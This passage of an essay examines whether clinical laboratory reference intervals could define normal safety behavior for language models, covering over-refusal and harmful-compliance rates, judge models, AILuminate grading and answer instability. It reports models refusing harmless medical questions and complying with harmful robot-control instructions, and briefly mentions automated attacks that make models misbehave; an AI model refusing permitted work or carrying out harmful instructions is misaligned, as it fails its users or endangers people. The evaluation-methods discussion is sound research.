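# Clinical reference intervals as a way to define normal safety behavior in AI models

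## What a reference interval is and what it would measure in a model

A reference interval is the range that contains a stated share, usually the central 95%, of the results from a defined group of people, usually healthy, on a laboratory test. Laboratories print the interval beside each patient's result because a result means very little on its own. Timbrell, in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, gives the example of a result of 51 (in arbitrary units). For C-reactive protein, a blood protein that rises with inflammation, 51 is far above the interval, and a doctor should find out why. For ferritin, a protein that stores iron, 51 is unremarkable and usually needs no action.

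*CLINIC* (2025), a healthcare test for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, measures how often each model refuses to answer harmless medical questions that contain alarming words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced, refused 0.1% of them in the languages with the most training text. That rate is among the lowest in the table, but the comparison doesn't show whether one should expect it of such a model, because nobody chose the models in the table as examples of good behavior. A rate so close to zero could come from a model that tells harmless questions from harmful ones very well, or from a model that refuses almost nothing.

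Reference intervals solved a similar problem for blood tests. Whether they could do the same for the safety behavior of models depends on how laboratories build them and what was wrong with the cruder ranges they replaced.

### Why laboratories gave up the "normal range"

Before the 1960s, each laboratory worked out its own "normal range". According to Timbrell, laboratories based these ranges on a poorly defined group of people they had labeled normal, and each range held only for that laboratory's own patients and methods. *An introduction to reference intervals (1)* (Higgins, 2009) says that laboratories favored medical students and their own staff because they were convenient. Hardly anyone asked whether these people were healthy or resembled the patients.

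The word "normal" describes a symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution in statistics, but it means "usual" in ordinary speech and "healthy" in a clinic. Higgins illustrates the difference with cholesterol. A level above 5.5 mmol/L may be usual in a population and still be bad for the people who have it. IUPAC, the international union of chemists, gives another reason for dropping the word, which is that normal individuals were very hard to find.

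In *Normal values and statistics* (1968), the Finnish clinical chemist Ralph Gräsbeck and his coauthor Fellman criticized the term "normal values" and the habit of assuming that results follow a bell curve. Real results often cluster at the low end, with a long tail of high values, as Gräsbeck recalled in *The evolution of the reference value concept* (2004). At a congress in 1969, he and Nils-Erik Saris proposed comparing the patient with proper control subjects instead, as an experimenter would. The profession was satisfied with normal values, by Gräsbeck's account in Westgard QC's *The latest on Reference Values and Reference Intervals*. The reformers also conceded that health is relative, since a person can be ill from one point of view and well from another.

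The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry set up an expert panel in 1970, and the panel published a six-part recommendation between 1987 and 1991. One part, Solberg and Stamm's *IFCC recommendation* (1991), covers measurement error and moving reference values from one laboratory to another. Higgins reproduces the panel's definitions, in which a reference individual is someone selected by defined criteria and the reference population consists of all such individuals. These definitions don't require good health, so a laboratory can build an interval from sick people as long as it states which sick people it used.

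Most laboratories now work from guideline EP28 of the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a nonprofit standards body. The first approved version dates from 1995, the second from 2000 and the third from 2008. *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (Horowitz, 2010) is the corrected text of the third edition. CLSI's catalogue lists no fourth edition and records that CLSI reviewed the third in April 2020 without changing its content. CLSI's *Verification of Reference Intervals in the Medical Laboratory Implementation Guide* (Budd, 2022) is a seven-page companion to EP28 and does not replace it. In May 2026 a study of Chinese children, *Establishment of reference intervals for 41 serum biochemical analytes*, still described EP28 as the most widely adopted framework.

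### The procedure in outline

A laboratory that wants to establish an interval from scratch first decides who belongs to the reference population. If the population is meant to be healthy, the laboratory usually excludes people who are ill or were recently in hospital, and perhaps smokers. The criteria depend on the test. Higgins points out that a past attack of jaundice might disqualify someone from a study of bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, but would hardly matter for sodium. Ideally, the laboratory would then choose people at random from everyone who qualifies. No laboratory manages that, but Higgins wants them to try, and above all to avoid recruiting only blood donors or their own colleagues.

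Next the laboratory defines the measurand, the exact quantity the test should measure, including the conditions of measurement. Time of day, fasting, posture and the delay before centrifuging the sample can all change a result. Clenching a fist while giving blood can falsely raise a patient's potassium reading. The laboratory has to follow the same protocol for patients as for its reference individuals, or the comparison is invalid.

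CLSI recommends at least 120 reference individuals. The simplest calculation sorts their results and excludes the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%, which leaves 114 of the 120 inside the interval and three beyond each limit. About one healthy person in twenty therefore falls outside the interval by definition, however good the test is.

The laboratory also has to decide whether one interval works for everyone. Partitioning gives subgroups their own intervals, which some need, but it requires another 120 people for each. Witt (2026), for example, argues that intervals from younger adults often make ordinary age-related changes look like disease.

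Establishing an interval this way is expensive, and CLSI's working group acknowledges that very few laboratories do it. Most take an interval from elsewhere, as *Verification of harmonized reference intervals in Croatia* confirmed in June 2026. They adapt it if the method or site differs (transference), then test locally whether it fits (verification). CLSI considers as few as 20 reference individuals enough for this test. Even for human blood, which changes much more slowly than language models do, Solberg and Stamm advised laboratories to keep the original data, watch for changes in the method and update the values when necessary.

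### What there is to measure in a model

A model's developer trains it, and its host runs it for users. The developer and host may be the same company, but Meta's Llama models, for example, are run by many hosts that had no part in training them. Users interact with a deployment, which is the model together with its host, settings, instructions, filters and tools. The same model can behave quite differently in a bank's chatbot than through a bare programming interface, because the bank has told its chatbot to discuss only banking.

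Safety testers send a model a fixed set of requests and sort the answers. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the user asked. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, such as GPT-4o-mini's 0.1%. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives an unsafe answer. Testers need both rates to judge a model, since one that refused every request would have a harmful compliance rate of zero but be useless.

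A judge, which may be a person but is very often another language model, decides which answers count as refusals and which as unsafe. When the judge is a language model, the measuring instrument is the same kind of system as the one being measured, which has no close parallel in blood chemistry.

These laboratory terms carry over to AI fairly directly. The reference individuals would be models, or deployments of models. The measurand would be something like the over-refusal rate on a stated set of prompts, under stated settings, with a stated judge. The interval would hold the central 95% of the rates from a reference population defined beforehand. Each of these definitions raises a difficulty, and the worst may be deciding which models count as healthy.

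### What an expected range would be for

The most obvious use of a reference interval is to interpret a single score. Suppose a new model refuses 4% of harmless requests, and sound models of its kind refuse between 1% and 6% on the same test. (These figures are invented.) Then 4% is ordinary, and the tester can move on to other work. The tester couldn't have known this from the score alone.

The chance that a healthy person has at least one result outside its interval rises with the number of tests. Timbrell repeats Whyte and Kelly's calculation that if each test has a 5% chance of putting a healthy person outside the interval, and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* results fall inside is (1 − 0.05)^*n*. For ten tests that is about 60%, so roughly four healthy people in ten will have at least one result outside. Safety tests commonly report separate scores for many kinds of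 harm. These scores are surely not independent, so the exact figure would be wrong, but an ordinary model would still fairly often have at least one score outside its interval.

Reference intervals also help people notice problems, whether in the patient or in the measurement. Laboratory software can hold back a result that lies far outside the interval until someone has checked it. One known cause of such results is contamination with a potassium-based additive from a collection tube, which a calcium measurement can confirm. Similarly, an over-refusal rate of 60% might mean that a developer has trained a model to be far too cautious, but it could equally mean that the host has put a new filter in front of the model or that the judge is labeling polite answers as refusals. Laboratories also use reflex testing, in which an abnormal result, such as one for thyroid-stimulating hormone, automatically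 triggers a second test. Safety testing could copy this by having an abnormal result on a cheap test trigger an expensive one.

The third use is to compare sites. When every laboratory had its own normal range, a patient treated in two regions could have results that couldn't be compared. A shared interval lets a doctor in one city interpret a result from another, as long as the two laboratories measure the same way. For models, the corresponding question is whether the same model behaves as expected at one host but not at another.

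None of these uses can determine whether a behavior is acceptable. Medicine makes that kind of judgment with decision limits, which are thresholds for action based on outcomes or risk, regardless of what share of the population lies beyond them.

### Whether anyone has built one

Nobody appears to have published a reference interval for the safety behavior of language models. The closest thing to one is probably AILuminate, a safety benchmark whose grades depend on comparison with a set of reference models. Several other things resemble a reference interval but are not one.

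A reference interval is most easily confused with a spread of scores. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tests 72 models as possible controllers for robots that look after patients, giving each model 270 harmful instructions. Harmful compliance ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%, with a mean of 54.4% and a standard deviation of 27.8 points. For bell-shaped data, the textbook limits are the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations, which here gives roughly 0% and 109%, so no model could fall outside them. The data may well not be bell-shaped, but ranking the models and trimming 2.5% from each end would still leave most of the 17 Llama models inside, and those models carried out four in five harmful instructions on average. Neither method gives a reference interval here because the first step, selecting a suitable reference group, is missing.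 The 72 were simply the models under test, and 37 of them complied more than half the time.

Reference intervals can also be confused with confidence intervals, because both come with the figure 95%. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (November 2026), a study of seven models, gives 95% confidence intervals for the rate at which each model misbehaves in a given condition. Such an interval expresses how precisely the researchers know one model's rate, and more test episodes would make it narrower. A reference interval describes how much sound models differ from one another. If sound models do differ, extra prompts will not shrink the interval to a point. The study also has a "reference" for each comparison, but it is generally the same model under a different condition, not a population of other models.

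*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) applies another idea from medicine to AI models. Routine blood tests at rest can look much the same for a healthy liver and a badly scarred one, and a static accuracy score may likewise fail to show that a model has stopped reasoning properly. The researchers therefore tested seven models under stress. Four of them belong to the Qwen3 family, and seven related models are far too few to set percentile limits.

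*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025; accepted by *AI & Society* in July 2026) starts from the observation that doctors acted against smoking decades before anyone understood how smoke causes cancer. It suggests that institutions might similarly find risky patterns in AI advice without understanding how models work internally. (*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, by Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), has a similar title but is about the effects of AI on human health.) Tempest-Walters would record every exchange between a professional and an AI system in eight fields: the task, the AI's conclusion, its stated reasons, a risk level, a score for agreement with policy, a score for support in the evidence, whether the professional overrode the advice, and what they used instead. A language model would rate each score as high, medium or low.

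So far the evidence is a small demonstration. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients, each of whom had one plan from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 and one from a board of specialists. It scored all 57 plans twice, and 84% of the policy scores and 81% of the evidence scores were identical in both runs. This is decent repeatability, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. Tempest-Walters acknowledges this, and also that using one opaque model to mark another is circular.

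The important difference here is what triggers an alarm. Tempest-Walters flags any output with a medium or low score, based on a comparison with a document such as a clinical guideline. An answer that contradicts the guideline scores low even if every model gives it. A reference interval is instead based on what a chosen population does. The framework would usefully let a hospital monitor how its scores are distributed and notice when they shift, but it contains no expected range for them. In the demonstration, 47% of GPT-4's plans scored high on policy, compared with 68% of the board's, but nobody could have looked up whether 47% was usual for a model of that kind.

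## Which models could serve as the healthy population

Setting a reference interval for AI models would first require choosing which models to measure. Henny, Vassault and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendation for the review of biological reference intervals in medical laboratories*, call choosing the people the main difficulty in setting medical intervals, and warn that bad recruitment can skew the limits whichever statistical method the laboratory uses.

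### How laboratories choose healthy people

CLSI leaves the criteria for good health to each laboratory, since no universal definition exists. The laboratory has to write these criteria down so that others can judge how healthy its reference individuals were. At a minimum, it gives each candidate a questionnaire. CLSI's sample questionnaire includes questions about whether candidates consider themselves healthy and what medicines they take. The laboratory can add a physical examination or other blood tests.

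*Verification of harmonized reference intervals in Croatia* excluded volunteers who reported a disease, drank regularly, used addictive substances or had not fasted. High blood pressure disqualified a volunteer only if it required regular medication. Some volunteers were hospital staff, the convenient group that Higgins warned against, but they had to pass a questionnaire.

Laboratories can apply the criteria before or after they take samples. For a well-studied test, CLSI suggests screening people before drawing blood, because the literature already shows which conditions affect the result. For a new test, nobody knows this, so the laboratory can ask more questions, measure everyone, and decide afterwards whom to exclude. Safety tests for models are new in this sense, but a tester who has already seen the scores could, even without meaning to, pick exclusions that produce a convenient interval.

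The evidence of health should come from somewhere other than the test itself. For *Establishment of Reference Intervals for Lithium Heparin Plasma Potassium in Adults*, researchers enrolled 416 people and kept 296. They excluded people with abnormal results for liver function, kidney function, thyroid function or homocysteine (an amino acid), and they discarded visibly spoiled samples. If they had excluded people for having high potassium, the upper limit would have reflected what they already considered high. The other tests also have reference limits, so laboratories partly rely on existing reference intervals to set new ones. But the reasoning isn't circular, because doctors can also recognize kidney disease from symptoms, scans and biopsies.

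An easier way is to take results from an existing hospital database and use statistics to remove the unhealthy ones. This assumes that most results, even from hospital patients, look normal. CLSI considers the resulting intervals rough estimates at best, though other specialists rate them more highly. The equivalent for models would be to download leaderboard results and remove the unsound models in the same way. That seems much riskier, since nobody has shown that most models on a leaderboard are sound, and those in the robot-control benchmark often were not.

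### How much the screening matters

A few unhealthy people in the reference group can move a limit a long way. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* gives an example with 100 people and a disease that weakens the retina's electrical response to light. The lower limit is the third-smallest result. If three of the 100 have the disease undiagnosed, one of their results becomes the limit, and patients with milder disease will look healthy.

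The best-documented case is cardiac troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Doctors diagnose a heart attack partly from a troponin level above the 99th percentile of a healthy population, rather than the usual 97.5th. Koerbin, Abhayaratna and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of population selection on 99th percentile values*, measured troponin in apparently healthy people from the community, then screened them for hidden disease with blood tests for kidney function and heart strain, a medical history, an examination and an ultrasound scan of the heart. More than half of the subjects failed the screening, and excluding them lowered the limit for one form of the protein, troponin I, from 22.9 to 10.3 ng/L among men under 75. A man with 15 ng/L would therefore be normal under the first limit but abnormal under the second.

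Stricter screening doesn't always have such a large effect. Collinson, Heung and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Population selection on the 99th percentile reference value*, started with 545 people over 45 and applied increasingly strict criteria. The limit fell for two commercial troponin tests but not for a third. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Determination of high‐sensitivity cardiac troponin T upper reference limits*, screened 1,639 people in Shenyang with a questionnaire, blood tests and electrocardiograms, then also excluded anyone with high blood pressure, excess weight or abnormal blood fats. This left 932 people and lowered the overall limit only from 18 to 16 ng/L, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. Perhaps the earlier screening had already excluded most of the people who would have raised the limit.

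The same study shows that a questionnaire can miss many people with a health condition. All 1,639 participants had reported no history of high blood pressure, but when the researchers took their blood pressure, 277 of them, about one in six, had high readings.

Comparisons between studies also suggest that stricter screening lowers the limit, though the evidence is weaker. For one manufacturer's test, *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* lists a men's limit of 36 ng/L from an American group screened only by questionnaire, and 14 ng/L from an Australian group screened by medical history and blood markers. The two populations differ, so screening may not explain the whole gap. Aakre, Saenger and colleagues point out in *Analytical Considerations in Deriving 99th Percentile Upper Reference Limits* that such differences in limits can lead two hospitals to diagnose the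 same patient differently. Their committee recommends a common list of exclusions, including diabetes, kidney disease, smoking and a hospital stay within the last three months. Heart scans would lower the limit further, but the committee doesn't require them because they cost too much.

### The argument for a population of models

To put models in the place of healthy people, one has to accept four premises:

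1. Testers can identify healthy models without using the safety test they are trying to calibrate.
2. Enough of these models exist.
3. The models are roughly independent of one another.
4. They resemble the models that testers want to judge.

If all four premises hold, the central 95% of the group's scores is the range to expect from a sound model. Each premise has a fairly good counterpart in medicine, but each is doubtful for models, and the obvious ways to fix one tend to weaken another.

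### Finding healthy models without the test

Suppose a tester wants a reference interval for the harmful compliance rate and admits only models that comply with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The upper limit will then be below 5% regardless of how safely models really behave, because the tester selected them by the same rate the interval is meant to describe. This circularity is a bigger problem for models than for blood potassium because safety has fewer independent signs than health does. There is no independent test that everyone accepts as settling whether a language model is safe.

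A model can also score well on safety because it fails to understand harmful requests. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, describes a pilot test of models that take both images and text. Some of the open models looked "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the harmful request. A tester who selected on scores alone would count these models as healthy, but they might stop looking healthy once a developer improved their comprehension.

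The evidence therefore has to come from outside the test. One candidate criterion is that the model has no known serious incident. Like a questionnaire that asks people about their blood pressure, this is only as reliable as the earlier checks for problems. It also depends heavily on how much the model has been used. If each conversation carries the same small chance *p* of a serious incident, the chance of none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*. A clean record over 3,000 conversations is therefore compatible with an incident rate as high as one in a thousand, even if every incident would have been noticed. A model with a rate of one in a million will have about a thousand incidents in a billion conversations. A rule of "no known incidents" would exclude that model and admit one that hardly anybody has used. Incidents per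 conversation would be a fairer measure, if hosts published the number of conversations.

A completed outside audit may be closer to a medical examination, depending on what the auditors examine. If they mostly send the model harmful requests and count the unsafe answers, they are repeating the kind of test the interval is meant to interpret, and the selection is circular again. An audit would add more if it covered how the developer trained the model, how the host handles complaints, or what the model did in real use. A model can also complete an audit without passing it, and requiring a pass means somebody has to set a standard before the interval exists.

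Long uneventful use is probably the most convincing of these criteria, because real users try things that testers don't think of. But developers replace their models quickly, so by the time a model has a two-year record, few people are likely to still want to judge new models against it.

Testers could also follow the potassium study and select models on other behaviors, for example by admitting models with low harmful compliance and then measuring their over-refusal. This avoids selecting models on the behavior being measured, but it can introduce a bias. Kidney disease tends to raise potassium, so excluding people with poor kidney function removes misleading results. In models, however, low harmful compliance can come with high over-refusal, because a very cautious model may refuse many harmless requests along with the harmful ones. Selecting strictly for low harmful compliance could therefore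 fill the reference group with overcautious models and make a high over-refusal rate look normal.

Testers could still select a healthy population, probably by combining several weak criteria, as troponin studies do, and publishing the limit under each one. If the limit hardly moved as the criteria tightened, as in Shenyang, they could have some confidence in it. If it halved, they would know that the group still contained many unhealthy models, or at least that the limit depended mostly on the choice of criteria.

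### Whether there are enough of them, and whether they are relatives

Public repositories hold many models, and companies have built many deployments on top of them, but screening would quickly shrink this supply. If testers wanted CLSI's 120 reference individuals and lost more than half of their candidates, as Koerbin and colleagues did, they would need to start with more than 240.

The larger problem is that many of the candidates are closely related. Most downloadable models are copies of a few base models with further training on extra examples. Developers also train models on the answers of other models, which is called distillation. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own R1, so each is related to both R1 and the model it started from. Even developers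 that start from scratch use much of the same public web text, some of which now comes from other developers' models.

Imagine a laboratory that recruited 120 people from twelve families of ten. It would have 120 results but would know less than if it had tested 120 strangers. For the precision of an average, statisticians estimate the number of independent results as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of individuals, *m* the size of each family and *ρ* the correlation between members of a family. With a correlation of 0.5, the 120 people are worth about 22 strangers, and with 0.1 they are worth about 63. (Both correlations are invented. A real study would have to estimate the figure from its models' scores, separately for each behavior.)

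The formula is for averages. The limits of an interval behave somewhat differently, but they can be distorted more visibly. With 120 models, only three lie above the upper limit. If a family of ten shares an unusual training decision, all three could easily come from that family, and one developer's choice would then set the limit for everybody. The robot-control benchmark included more than enough Llama models for this to happen.

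Some evidence, however, suggests that models can differ in their weaknesses, whatever text they have in common. PRISM Eval, a company that contributed to AILuminate, searched automatically for ways to make models misbehave. Ghosh and colleagues report that a technique that worked on one system was often less effective on another. But this was a preliminary comparison of three systems, and attacks designed against one model are a stricter test of similarity than a fixed list of ordinary requests. Two models could need quite different attacks and still refuse the same harmless question about how to kill a computer process.

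The simplest remedy would be to admit one model from each family, which would restore some independence but shrink the sample. Probably only dozens of developers train large language models from scratch, and some of their models would fail the health criteria. Counting deployments instead of models would enlarge the sample, but a hundred customer-service chatbots running on the same model would still belong to one family.

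### Whether they resemble the models under test

Medicine has an old disagreement about how healthy the reference population should be. *Selecting clinically relevant populations for reference intervals* argues that the population should be people in reasonable health, not people without any clinical or laboratory issue at all. Its reason is that doctors use the intervals to exclude disease in people who seek care, most of whom have troublesome but not life-threatening complaints. CLSI similarly rejects young, healthy adults as a universal "gold standard", though it concedes that some changes with age are signs of poor health.

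Troponin testing illustrates a drawback of the strict approach. The recommended limit comes from people without heart disease, but doctors order the test for patients who are already ill. *True 99th centile of high sensitivity cardiac troponin for hospital patients* warns that applying the limit to these patients can lead to misdiagnosis when the rest of the clinical picture doesn't fit a heart attack.

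A badly matched reference group can also lead doctors to miss disease. Timbrell notes that Black people tend to have higher vitamin B12 levels than other groups, while most B12 intervals come from white populations. A Black patient with a real deficiency may therefore fall inside the interval, and Timbrell thinks doctors have probably missed cases this way.

In the AILuminate pilot with images and text, commercial systems generally gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, while some open ones reached 14%. If a tester judged a commercial system by an interval built from the open models, the system's rate of unsafe answers could rise from 0.5% to 8% and still fall within the interval. An interval built from the commercial systems might flag nearly every open model, including some that are adequate for their purpose.

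For most testers, the relevant group is presumably competent, ordinary deployments with some known quirks, rather than the few systems that have been tested most carefully. But testers know the least about ordinary deployments, so it's hardest to establish health in the group that best resembles the models under test. Aakre and colleagues describe a similar problem in troponin studies. They want older people to be fairly represented, but acknowledge that it's difficult to recruit many completely healthy people over 60.

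### AILuminate, the nearest existing practice

MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its computer speed tests, developed AILuminate with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Version 1.0 sends a chatbot single requests in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy. A panel of judge models labels whether each answer violates the benchmark's standard. The chatbot's score *S* is the percentage of answers labeled as violations, which is close to a harmful compliance rate.

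To turn the score into a grade, AILuminate compares it with a reference. Ghosh and colleagues call a model accessible if it has fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and relatively open weights, meaning that others can download it. They take the two accessible models with the best scores on the benchmark and use the worse of those two scores as the reference. They do this for the overall score and again for each hazard, so the reference for privacy may come from one model and the reference for hate speech from the other. The grade depends on the ratio

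*S*\* = system score / reference score.

Suppose the two best accessible models score 0.8% and 1.2% (invented figures). The reference is then 1.2%, and the grades are as follows.

| Grade | Rule | System score, if the reference is 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Very Good | *S*\* of 0.5 or less | 0.6% or less |
| Good | *S*\* between 0.5 and 1.5 | between 0.6% and 1.8% |
| Fair | *S*\* from 1.5 to just under 3 | from 1.8% to just under 3.6% |
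| Poor | *S*\* of 3 or more | 3.6% or more |

The top grade, Excellent, ignores the reference and requires a score of 0.1% or less.

A system that scores 0.9% has a ratio of 0.75 and gets a Good. If the best accessible models later improve to 0.3% and 0.4%, the same system has a ratio of 2.25 and drops to Fair, although its behavior hasn't changed. The designers intend this, and they expect improvements in the reference models to raise the general expectation of safety. They also wanted a target that present technology can reach, and the rule guarantees that at least two accessible models earn a Good or better. The grades are meant for buyers who must make a yes-or-no decision. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons describes them as something a nonexpert can understand and reason with.

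Ghosh and colleagues think the ratio also substantially reduces the effect of judge errors on grades, because their judge tends to label safe answers as violations for the reference models too. This is only partly convincing. The error cancels if the judge misses a fixed share of violations, but false alarms remain because they add a similar amount to both scores. For example, if a reference model really violates 1% of the time and a system violates 3% of the time, the system should earn a Poor. If the judge also flags 2% of all safe answers, the scores become about 3.0% and 4.9%. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7, and the system gets a Fair.

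AILuminate's reference is a comparator, not a reference interval. Two scores can't show where the central 95% of sound models lie, and the cut-offs of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 are fixed multiples of the reference, not percentiles. If sound models vary a lot, many of them will get a Fair grade. If they hardly vary, a system at 1.4 times the reference could be a clear outlier and still get a Good. The reference models were also chosen for their scores on the same benchmark. That is reasonable for setting a demanding target, but such circular selection would invalidate a reference interval.

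AILuminate's grading also has no lower limit on violations. Having fewer always helps the grade, even if the chatbot achieves this by refusing everything, whereas a laboratory investigates potassium that is too low as well as too high. MLCommons discourages developers from tuning a system to refuse the benchmark's topics, but this doesn't change how violations are graded.

One also could not get an interval simply by trimming the published results. MLCommons chose the first systems mainly by public interest in their developers, and let companies that sponsored the work choose to be included. It added OLMo, an older open model from a nonprofit, as a control because its developers had done less to optimize it for safety. OLMo is therefore closer to a known patient than to a reference individual. Some of the other systems ran behind their developers' own interfaces, possibly with extra safeguards,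 so the list mixes bare models with full deployments.

Later releases have kept the method. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported, and MLCommons also grades the French results against two accessible models. Its English results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, describes a "Good" grade as a competitive level of safety for the current state of the art, which fairly describes what the ratio measures. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* also tells readers not to rely on the benchmark alone and to consider assessments by qualified third parties.

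## Measuring the same behavior in the same way

A reference interval is valid only for results measured in the same way. In 1949, cholesterol results varied by about 24% from one American laboratory to another, according to *Cholesterol Measurement* (1994), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Even if one laboratory had built a perfect interval from well-chosen people, the others couldn't have used it. By 1983 the variation had fallen to about 6%. Testers of AI models could copy some of what the laboratories did to reduce it.

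### Where variation in a blood test comes from

Time of day, meals and posture cause part of the variation before the blood reaches an instrument. A person's serum iron can change by 30% to 50% within a day, as *Variation in Laboratory Reports* notes, and a fatty meal alters blood fats for about nine hours. *Standardised Resting Time Prior to Blood Sampling and Diurnal Variation* repeats the usual rule for limiting this variation, which is to take samples in the morning, after at least 15 minutes of rest. Mistakes are also common at this stage. *Effect of Early Tourniquet Release on Hemolysis in Emergency Department Phlebotomy* cites a hospital laboratory where 68.2% of documented errors occurred before analysis.

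The instrument adds two kinds of error. Random error scatters repeated results around their average, while systematic error, or bias, shifts them all in one direction. In GAO's example, an analyzer tests a sample ten times and reads 220 each time, but the true value is 200. The analyzer has no random error but a bias of 10%. *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* (Abdel Ghafar and El-Masry, 2021) traces bias mainly to calibration, so a laboratory can usually remove it by finding the cause.

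A person's cholesterol also varies from week to week. Its standard deviation is about 6.1% of the person's average, and some people vary much more. GAO describes a patient whose level fell from nearly 300 mg/dL to just over 220 in a week. In another study, researchers tested 20 people weekly for four weeks, and 40% of them moved into or out of a risk category.

GAO combines these sources for a single cholesterol test. With a bias of 3%, random error of 3% and within-person variation of 6.1%, the total error is

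3 + 1.96 × √(3² + 6.1²) ≈ 16%.

A person whose true level is 240 mg/dL could therefore get a result anywhere from 201 to 279. Averaging two tests halves the sum under the square root, which reduces the total to about 12%, but averaging more tests doesn't reduce the 3% bias.

### The same sources in a model

For a model, the conditions before the test are mostly the prompts and the settings. The wording of a prompt can change how often a model refuses. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked several older models to judge whether texts were offensive, using prompts that varied in how strongly they insisted on an answer. Models tended to refuse more when the prompt didn't insist, in which case Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time. Rewording made almost no difference on a different task, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

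The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, can matter even more. *RefusalBench* (2026), which sends models requests about biological research, tested four alternative system prompts on five models with 36 requests. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models. For the other models they changed by 27 to 87 points, mostly under the wording that stressed safety restrictions. A laboratory can correct for a method that always reads 5% high, but no single correction would work here, because the same system prompt can affect models by very different amounts.

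Language also belongs on the list. *RefusalBench* cites earlier work in which dialect, phrasing and formatting all changed refusal rates, so a rate measured in English may not hold in Swahili. The last major setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely piece, which is called greedy decoding.

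The judge corresponds to the laboratory instrument, and the differences between a model's answers to the same request correspond to within-individual variation. The second comparison is loose, because a person's cholesterol changes when the body changes, whereas a model with fixed weights stays the same and samples another answer. The variation is easier to study in a model, since a tester can ask the same question a hundred times in a minute, while a doctor has to wait weeks.

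### One complete measurand

The term "over-refusal rate" therefore does not fully describe what someone measured. The table below gives an example of a full description. Its choices are invented, and others would be equally reasonable.

| What to fix | One possible choice |
|---|---|
| Model and host | A named version of the model, run by a named host |
| Additions | No system prompt, tools or extra filters |
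| Requests | Version 2 of a fixed list of 1,000 requests in English |
| Evidence that they are harmless | Three reviewers, who all agree |
| Conversation | Each request alone in a new conversation |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, answers of up to 512 tokens (pieces of words) |
| Repeats | Five answers to each request |
| Judge | A named version of a downloadable model, at temperature 0, with a fixed prompt |
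| Labels | Refusal, partial answer or full answer; only the first counts as a refusal |
| Failures | Empty answers and technical errors excluded, and their number reported |
| Period | All answers collected within one week |
| Result | Refusals as a percentage of all valid answers |

Changing any row changes the measurand, so the old interval may no longer apply. Some rows surely matter less than others, but a tester can only find out which by varying them one at a time, as *RefusalBench* did with the system prompt.

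The second row also depends on what the tester wants to know. To compare bare models, the tester removes the system prompt, much as a laboratory asks patients to fast. A tester who wants to compare deployments should leave each one's own system prompt in place, because the differences it causes are real differences between the deployments.

### Asking the same question twenty times

The most detailed evidence on variation between answers comes from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), which tested four models on 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model received every request under 20 sampling settings, which combined four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

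Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 settings.

| Model | Refusal rate | Requests that changed label: all 20 settings | Temperature 0 only | Temperature 1.0 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

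A model's answers can change between runs even at temperature 0, when it always takes the most likely next token. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Llama gave exactly the same text under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Some of the changed labels also came from the judge.

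The changes were concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. A list with more copyright requests would have made the same models look less stable, which is one more reason to keep the list fixed.

To test how far a single answer can be trusted, Larsen then measured how often its label matched the majority label from five seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, the labels matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1.0, and 92.5% when Larsen pooled all the temperatures. Three answers per request raised the agreement at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%. These figures are probably a little too high, because each answer was one of the five that determined the majority. The majority label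 is also only the most common one and could be wrong.

Larsen concludes that testing each request once is unreliable. That is right if someone wants a verdict on a particular request, but a reference interval would usually describe a rate over many requests, and there the random changes partly cancel. If request *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of being refused, and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the overall rate from run to run is

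√(Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / *n*.

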